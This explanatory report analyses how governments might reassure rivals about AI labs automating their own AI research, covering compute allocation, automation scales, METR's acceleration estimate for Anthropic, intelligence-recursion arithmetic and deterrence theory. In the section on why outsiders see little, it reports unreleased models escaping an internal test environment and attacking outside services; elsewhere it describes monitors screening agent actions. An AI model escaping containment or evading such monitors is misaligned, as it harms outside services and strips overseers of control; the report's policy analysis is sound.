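# Reassuring Rival States About the Internal Use of AI Models to Automate AI Research

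## What is internal use of AI for AI research, and what would it mean to reassure a rival about it?

Internal use of an AI model means a developer or government using the model inside its own organisation, whether or not outsiders can use it too. The relevant developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Their staff use the models for the same office tasks as customers do, and also to write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results that go into building the next model. This second use is called automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI, with a role ranging from assistance under human direction to full autonomy.

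Some strategists think rival states should fear automated AI research more than any other use of AI. Better models might help developers build still better ones faster, and the state whose developers automated research first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the others whatever they do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond to such a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that wanted to prevent such sabotage would have to convince its rivals that its laboratories are not doing what the rivals fear.

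### How a developer builds a model and spends its chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In pre-training, thousands of linked chips process an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training code adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment of text slightly better. Post-training then turns this raw model into a useful one. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, and the training code adjusts the weights to make the behavior that led to correct attempts more likely.

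Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. According to Anthropic, big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. So a typical experiment is modest, with a researcher training a small model twice, once with a change and once without, and comparing the two. If the gain holds at larger sizes, the change goes into the next big training run.

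The chips thus have three main uses. Training produces a model, inference runs a finished model, and experiments show what works. Inference for customers brings in the revenue. A developer's own AI agents are models that run in a loop with tools, issuing commands and acting on the results. Their reasoning is inference, and the trials they launch are experiments, so they use the chips in both ways. A developer can also move much of its hardware from one use to another as its priorities change.

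AI developers mostly keep secret how they divide their chips among different uses. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that companies publish the breakdown among pre-training, reinforcement learning, other post-training, research that involves no training (such as generating synthetic data) and commercial inference. The law requires companies to disclose hardly any of the information on IFP's list, and only fragments have come out so far. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a newspaper report of September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one July week went to safety work. That percentage doesn't show how much computing power goes to research rather than to customers, which is the figure a rival would want.

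### An agent's working day

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer asks an agent to speed up the code that trains a small model without changing what the model learns. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar test. The details below are invented but ordinary.

The agent reads the code and runs it unchanged to get a baseline. Each training step takes 200 milliseconds, including 60 when the chips sit idle waiting for the next batch of data. The agent proposes loading each batch while the chips are still processing the previous one. Monitoring software checks the command before it runs. Mint reports that every agent action at Anthropic goes through such a check, usually within seconds, and in August 2026 the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. The experiment starts on a handful of chips, and the step time falls to 145 milliseconds. Next the agent tries storing some intermediate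 results at lower precision. That cuts the step time to 110 milliseconds, but the small model makes more errors than the baseline, so the agent discards the change.

By mid-afternoon it has tried about thirty variants and written a report on the one worth keeping, listing the time it saves and the checks it passed. An automated reviewer scans the new code for bugs and security flaws. The engineer reads the report, asks for one more run to rule out luck, and approves the change. She or her manager decides whether the next large training run will use it.

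In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. At that scale, people to review the agents' work become scarce, and Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. From outside the building, the only noticeable sign of the engineer's day might have been the power the chips were drawing.

### From assistance to intelligence recursion

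How far a laboratory has automated its research depends on how much of such a day still needs the engineer. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, offers one way to grade this. It is modeled on O\*NET, the American government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It splits a frontier company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale for its own index, with levels from AL0 to AL5. Intelligence recursion, the most extreme form of automated AI research, lies beyond the top level.

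| Step | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (AL0) | People do everything | Engineers write training code by hand |
| Assistance (below AL3) | The model supplies fragments and a person assembles them | A researcher asks a chatbot for a short function and pastes it into a file |
| Collaboration (AL3) | AI does large portions of a task under close human direction | An agent rewrites a data-loading program while an engineer corrects it at every turn |
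| Leading (AL4) | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | An engineer points an agent at a fault that is crashing training jobs; it finds the cause and confirms a fix |
| Full autonomy (AL5) | AI identifies a problem, then devises, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved | A system notices that training runs waste memory and installs a remedy nobody asked for |
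| Intelligence recursion | Many AI systems design their successors without human researchers | Thousands of copies of one model plan and train the next, which then takes over |

The crashed jobs are a real case from Anthropic, where an upgrade had brought down tens of thousands of them. Claude, with little more than some text and access to the machines, traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic doesn't assign the case a level, but it fits AL4 because the engineer supplied the goal and hardly any method. An April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety is harder to place. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Choosing the problem separates AL4 from AL5. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, but the company says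 Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

Full autonomy on one task falls far short of recursion, which needs autonomy on every task that matters, with the output feeding into the next round. Hendrycks and colleagues define intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from AI-assisted research. They ask the reader to imagine an AI that matches a world-class researcher, works at 100 times human pace and exists in 10,000 copies, which together would supply the labour of a million researchers. They then consider a far smaller speed-up, tenfold overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. This caution is sensible because the parts of the work that do not speed up limit the overall pace. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth went at its old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster.

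Neither AI laboratories nor the people who study them have a common scale for measuring the automation of AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic described its progress by the share of its code that Claude writes; three months later it used Epoch AI's levels. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grades AI systems by how much they multiply the labour of AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures that includes the capital share of research spending, roughly the share a company spends on machines rather than people. These measures can give different pictures of the same laboratory. For example, a laboratory might hand a quarter of its tasks to agents but barely speed up if the remaining tasks limit its pace. A rival that compares two laboratories' announcements may therefore be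 comparing different quantities.

### Why outsiders see so little

The world normally learns that a model exists when its developer launches it. The developer usually publishes test results, customers find out what the model can and cannot do, and competitors compare it with their own. A model that its developer uses only internally has no launch, no customers, and often no public name.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses the term "internal deployment" for systems that a developer makes available only to itself. Internal use also includes research that staff do with models anyone can buy, and a rival worried about the pace of progress has reason to care about both. The report starts from the premise that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. OpenAI,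 for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The report also describes a loop, which can run without any release, in which a company uses its best system for AI research, the research produces a better system, and the company delegates more of the next round to that one.

Safety testing also developed around product launches. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares pre-release testing with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products whose main danger is to the buyer. A model that does research for its developer can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. IFP points out that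 neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its controls had failed.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, provide little of the missing information. Chan and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. A high score on a coding test shows that a model could do a job, but not how many copies are doing it. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, outsiders depend almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies" for the rest. Anthropic itself notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

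### The security dilemma and the ways out of it

States that cannot see into each other's laboratories have reason to assume the worst, and that assumption can do damage even when it is false. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A government that fears invasion moves troops to the border, its neighbour sees them and moves its own, and both are now closer to war. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly attribute competition over AI to states' need to protect themselves rather than a wish to dominate. A government might encourage its companies to automate AI research only to avoid falling behind, and a rival that saw only secrecy and speed would have good reason to do the same.

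Reassurance means convincing a rival that one is not doing, or does not intend to do, what it fears. Words alone do little, because a state with aggressive plans would say the same thing. Actions are more convincing when such a state would be reluctant to take them. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units for crossing rivers under fire, which an army needs mainly to attack.

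A confidence-building measure is a more modest step, such as a notification or a visit, that lowers mistrust without necessarily limiting anything. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead, but they did not limit how many they could hold.

Verification means checking a declaration or promise without having to trust the party that made it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia while Soviet inspectors watched those of a plant in Utah. Anthropic cites the treaty as evidence that states can build verification for complex technologies, and adds that such regimes took decades. Passing an inspection does not always reassure a rival, because the inspection covers only what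 the inspectors came to check and the rival may be worried about something else.

### Three questions a rival may ask

A government may want to know what a foreign developer can do, what it is doing, or what it intends. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open or make them more pressing.

A developer's capability depends on how many chips it has and how good its best models are, including those it has not released. Outsiders can partly estimate this from chip sales, the size of data centres and the scores of public models. But even accurate information about capability would do little to reassure a rival, because any company with enough chips to serve millions of customers also has enough to run a very large number of research agents.

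What a developer is doing is a narrower question, and a more useful one for reassurance. It covers how many agents are working on AI research, what share of the computing power they use, and whether people still choose the problems. Anthropic's index is an attempt to answer this question, but the company built it from its own internal records. Any answer also goes out of date quickly, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to research without building anything. A government that wanted to reassure a rival might not have this information. IFP argues that the United States lacks the institutions to keep up with technical signs of progress towards full automation, and suggests placing government experts inside the companies. Until something like that happens, the US government would be vouching to China for work it cannot see.

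Intention is the hardest of the three to reassure a rival about, because no inspection reveals it directly. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so, but this is one company's statement, which its government could overrule and its successors could drop. Rivals therefore tend to judge intentions by what a state gives up, as Gorbachev gave up his river-crossing units. The equivalent in AI research is not obvious, because the agents that might build a dominant model also fix the company's ordinary software.

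## How much AI research do models already do, and does it speed up progress?

Most of the public evidence on automated AI research comes from one company. By late 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and running many of its experiments, while people still chose the problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which a small team wrote after eleven weeks inside the company, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025. Researchers disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused, and about whether it will lead to further speed-ups.

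### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's simplest measure is the share of its new code that Claude writes. In May 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged into the company's shared software, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

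Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

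The 26% figure for work that Claude led in August comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which was published in September 2026 and covers research as well as code. The index puts that share below 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

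Both steps rely on Claude, so the check might miss a tendency by Claude to overrate its own contribution. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least the level of collaboration, and a modest improvement can move many tasks into "leading" at about the same time.

In Anthropic's controlled tests, models do best when people fix the goal and the measure of success in advance. In one test, which involved speeding up a small model's training code, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold gain in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In an April 2026 safety project, agents had to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap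 between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Models' judgement about what to try next has improved more slowly. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model compare each model's proposed next step with the human's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time five months later. Because the test only used moments when the researcher had gone astray, it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than people overall.

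In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues, who work outside the companies, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, though they fit Anthropic's finding that its models are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to do.

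OpenAI announces milestones instead of an index. In September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. OpenAI's description of the intern sounds close to Anthropic's level AL4.

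Laboratories also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff at Anthropic estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated around twelve times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

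In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) also criticized the staff survey that Anthropic relied on in its February 2026 risk report, objecting to its sample size, the coarseness of its questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

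### Whether progress has sped up

A developer can automate many tasks without speeding up, so the pace of progress has to be measured separately. In August 2026 the measurements conflicted. IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up, while Anthropic's own results put its Mythos models on a higher trend line.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal records of benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5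 to 2.8).

The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would make its growth since then look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

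Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models, including three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the trend has otherwise stayed the same. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for intelligence recursion.) Adding the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. This may partly explain why Epoch AI saw no change.

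Even the internal scores mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement on messier work. Infobae also reports METR's caveat that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR's overall judgement was a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

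Anthropic's own account shifted over the same months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible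 that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document that placed Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, below the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true because the document concerns a single model, while the statement to regulators concerns where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic's August assurance is out of date under either statement.

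### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 and stressed how uncertain that number was. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The team was confident that Anthropic had not started to scale up its training runs faster than before, so it ruled that out as a cause.

The remaining factor is the chips that run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if the stock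 of chips stays fixed, but only twice as much if the chips double too. After accounting for growth in chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

The two estimates differ partly in what they count as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could reasonably credit AI with the effects of both the chips and the higher productivity. Outsiders cannot examine the disagreement much further because, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure from the public version.

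### How progress could feed on itself

A doubling of pace would worry a rival more if it led to further doublings. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, analyses this possibility. "Software" here means the algorithms and training methods that determine how much useful work a developer gets out of a given stock of chips. Research improves software with diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The parameter r measures these returns as the number of times that useful work per chip doubles when the total research effort ever spent on software doubles.

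Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When software doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. If r is exactly 1, total research effort must double for software to double again. The larger AI workforce can do that in the same time as before, so software keeps doubling in the same amount of time without any new chips.

If r is greater than 1, software doubles again before total research effort has doubled. Each doubling enlarges the AI workforce, which completes the next doubling sooner, so progress accelerates by itself. If r is less than 1, improvements become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The table gives three invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

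| Value of r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Nobody has observed r under these conditions, because no laboratory has yet handed all of its research to AI. The model also has no limit on how good software can get. In the last row, the time between doublings would eventually shrink to zero, which no real laboratory could achieve.

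### What could hold it back

Experiments need chips, which a bigger AI workforce does not supply. If labour and chips combine as they do in Greenblatt's formula, doubling the AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only about 46%. In that case, r would have to exceed about 1.8, instead of 1, before progress accelerated by itself. A developer can ease this limit by buying more chips or by improving its software so that each experiment needs less computation.

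Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly, people still need 10 days to do the rest, so the project goes only ten times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If the AI did its 90 days' worth ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of only 5.3 times.

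By the same arithmetic, automating the last tasks adds the most speed. If AI learned to do half of the remaining 10 days' work instantly, the speed-up would go from tenfold to twentyfold, although the automated share would rise only from 90% to 95%. Now suppose that the tasks Claude led in August had taken 26% of Anthropic's research time. If Claude had done them instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times faster. Much of any doubling would therefore have to come from the much larger body of work in which AI helps people. Similarly, Anthropic told METR that its gains come mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work, as quoted by thezvi. METR had warned in May that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

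The speedup depends heavily on whether people can work around the slow tasks. In the strictest case, every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and extra code is useless. If coding took half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double the code she produced in this case. An eightfold rise like Anthropic's would be possible only if coding had previously taken at least seven-eighths of her time. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied a range of standard economic models to the eightfold figure. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher produces.

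Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A reader commenting on Kwa's note suggested that agents may let teams test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Anthropic's 800 fixes also suggest that more output may not bring equally more progress, since some of the extra code goes to jobs that used to be too minor to do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company describes its shortage of human code reviewers as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

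METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training, experiments or data. It added that it was not confident and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. IFP takes seriously the possibility that full automation would only maintain the current rate of progress. Developers have sustained that rate while adding more researchers and chips, and if good ideas keep getting harder to find, automation might only offset that difficulty. IFP also mentions that data may run short, and that gains on checkable problems such as mathematics may not carry over to work without clear answers. Anthropic lists the supply of chips and electricity as further constraints, but thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed yet.

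### When AI might do all of it

IFP cites statements from the leadership of OpenAI and Anthropic that predict full automation of AI research by 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd's outside extrapolation of Anthropic's index, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. In METR's simple forecasting model, which IFP also cites, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

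Todd's method assumes that models will automate the hardest tasks as quickly as the easier ones, even though Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area by August. The METR model allows more time for the hardest tasks, and its 99% figure is still short of full automation. If models did 99% of the work instantly and people did the other 1% at human speed, research would go at most a hundred times faster. That would be an enormous change, but the human work would still limit the pace.

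Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up research. Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and thezvi notes that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article by Tech Trenches, points out that he wrote this eleven days after the company's shares began trading, in an essay that also asked Congress to slow the whole industry down. A chief executive in that position has reasons to sound both impressive and worried, so his statement is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

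### What a rival government can learn from these figures

Analysts in Beijing trying to judge how far American laboratories have automated AI research would get different answers from different sources. Epoch AI's benchmarks from August 2026 would suggest that nothing had changed. METR's estimate would suggest that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and Anthropic's Slack polls would suggest that its researchers worked twelve times faster. METR's estimate deserves the most weight because its team saw internal data and reached its own conclusions. But it covers only Anthropic, so the analysts would still have to guess about OpenAI and Google.

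Outside readers could not check METR's work either. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes the findings harder to verify. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The problem is greater with a rival government, which would want those details both to judge the danger and to catch up.

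These figures quickly go out of date. Anthropic's index described August but appeared in mid-September. A rival that feared intelligence recursion would care most about the tasks that still needed people, which are hard to judge from a published percentage. If the share of instantly automated work rose from 95% to 99%, the index would barely change, but the maximum possible speed-up would rise from twentyfold to a hundredfold.

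## Why might a rival state fear this use more than any other?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue from four premises that faster progress inside a foreign laboratory could produce far more than better software. Automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A large enough lead would bring weapons or economic power that no other state could match. The leading state could not convincingly promise to leave the others alone. And its developers might lose control of the process, which would endanger every country, including their own. A rival would therefore have reason to worry whether the project succeeded or failed.

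### Could a small lead become a large one?

The argument starts from the thought experiment described earlier, with 10,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. Hendrycks and colleagues base the speed on the rough pace of existing models. The number of copies is arbitrary and by now modest, since Anthropic was running about three times as many agents in August 2026. The big assumption is that each copy matches a world-class researcher, which Anthropic's agents do not.

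Hendrycks and colleagues also assume the tenfold overall speed-up, choosing it as a cautious case rather than deriving it from the size of the AI workforce. Under Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold pace on a fixed stock of chips needs about 66 times as much research labour. A laboratory with a few thousand staff would get far more than that from the equivalent of a million researchers, so a tenfold speed-up looks cautious if the AI researchers are as good as the thought experiment supposes. But nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range.

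In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far ahead. From 2022 to 2025 the United States kept its lead without any sudden jump, and China stayed only about six months behind. They also think China could very probably steal a leading model if it wanted to.

A reply posted under their article, apparently by a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a short gap in time can mean a large gap in capability. Suppose China stays six months behind the United States while both speed up. If both go twice as fast, China is behind by what used to be a year of progress, and if both go ten times as fast, by what used to be five years. The two countries' current closeness is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after one of them automated its research, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best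 Option*.

Stealing the models would narrow the gap, but only for a state with enough chips to run them. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China's shortage of chips might leave it uncompetitive even with identical models. Anthropic's planned protections for its models are sensible for safety, but they may make theft harder, which would take away one of a rival's reasons to stay calm.

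METR's estimate for Anthropic gives this premise some support, but doubling the pace would not by itself create a lead that nobody can close. Such a lead would require the self-reinforcing feedback described in the previous section.

### Would the lead bring power that rivals could not match?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any surviving missiles. They also describe an economic route to advantage, in which AI agents do skilled work and a nation's output depends on how many chips it has to run them.

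The second level of military advantage is much harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival could never test its plan in real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If the attacker missed a few dozen warheads, it could lose its cities. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

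The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s that Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite, spent heavily without coming close to a reliable missile defence. Better designs would help, but someone would still have to build, install and maintain thousands of interceptors. An AI system that does ten years of research in one cannot make manufacturing or construction ten times faster.

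Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar doubt to AI as a whole in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganise around it. Automated AI research avoids some of this delay because the developer is the first to use it. Armies adopt new technology much more slowly. Cyberweapons are the main exception because they need no factory, and they are also the most likely route to an advantage short of the nuclear level.

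*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50% if one country alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. Fearon's objection seems the stronger argument where a state has a secure nuclear arsenal. A state without one would have less protection and so more reason for fear.

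### Why would a promise not settle the matter?

A promise by the leading state never to use its advantage against anyone might fail even if everyone believed it was sincere. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational states may go to war even though war is costly and there should therefore always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason is that states hide their strength or their resolve. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal that it will later have the power to break.

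Suppose two states divide the benefits of a disputed region each year, and no court can enforce an agreement between them. The whole region is worth 1 a year. Each year counts for a tenth less than the one before, so holding the region forever is worth 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting a war, and the winner keeps the whole region. This year the states are equally strong, so each could expect 5 − 1 = 4 from fighting. Next year one of them will become permanently stronger. The table uses invented numbers to show the choice facing the other state.

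| Declining state's chance of winning a war next year | Most it can get from peace | What it can expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.15 | 4 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 0% | 1 | 4 |

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer the declining state the whole region this year, which is worth 1. From next year, though, it has no reason to give the declining state more than that state could gain by fighting. With a 20% chance of victory, that gain is 2 − 1 = 1, or 0.9 as valued today. Peace is therefore worth 1.9 in total to the declining state, which is less than it would get by attacking now. Both states would prefer a promise to share the region fairly forever, but nothing would make the rising state keep that promise next year.

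In Fearon's general form, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much next year counts relative to this one (0.9 in the example). The larger the coming shift in power, the stronger the temptation to attack early. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, finds that large, rapid shifts underlie several different paths to war. Automated AI research matters so much in this debate because it might cause an unusually large and rapid shift.

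A higher cost of war, by contrast, makes war less likely. If a war cost the declining state more than 4, it would keep the peace even in the bottom row. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so a frightened nuclear power has good reason to look for something less destructive, such as sabotage.

In this model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, rather than an attack. Before the First World War, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

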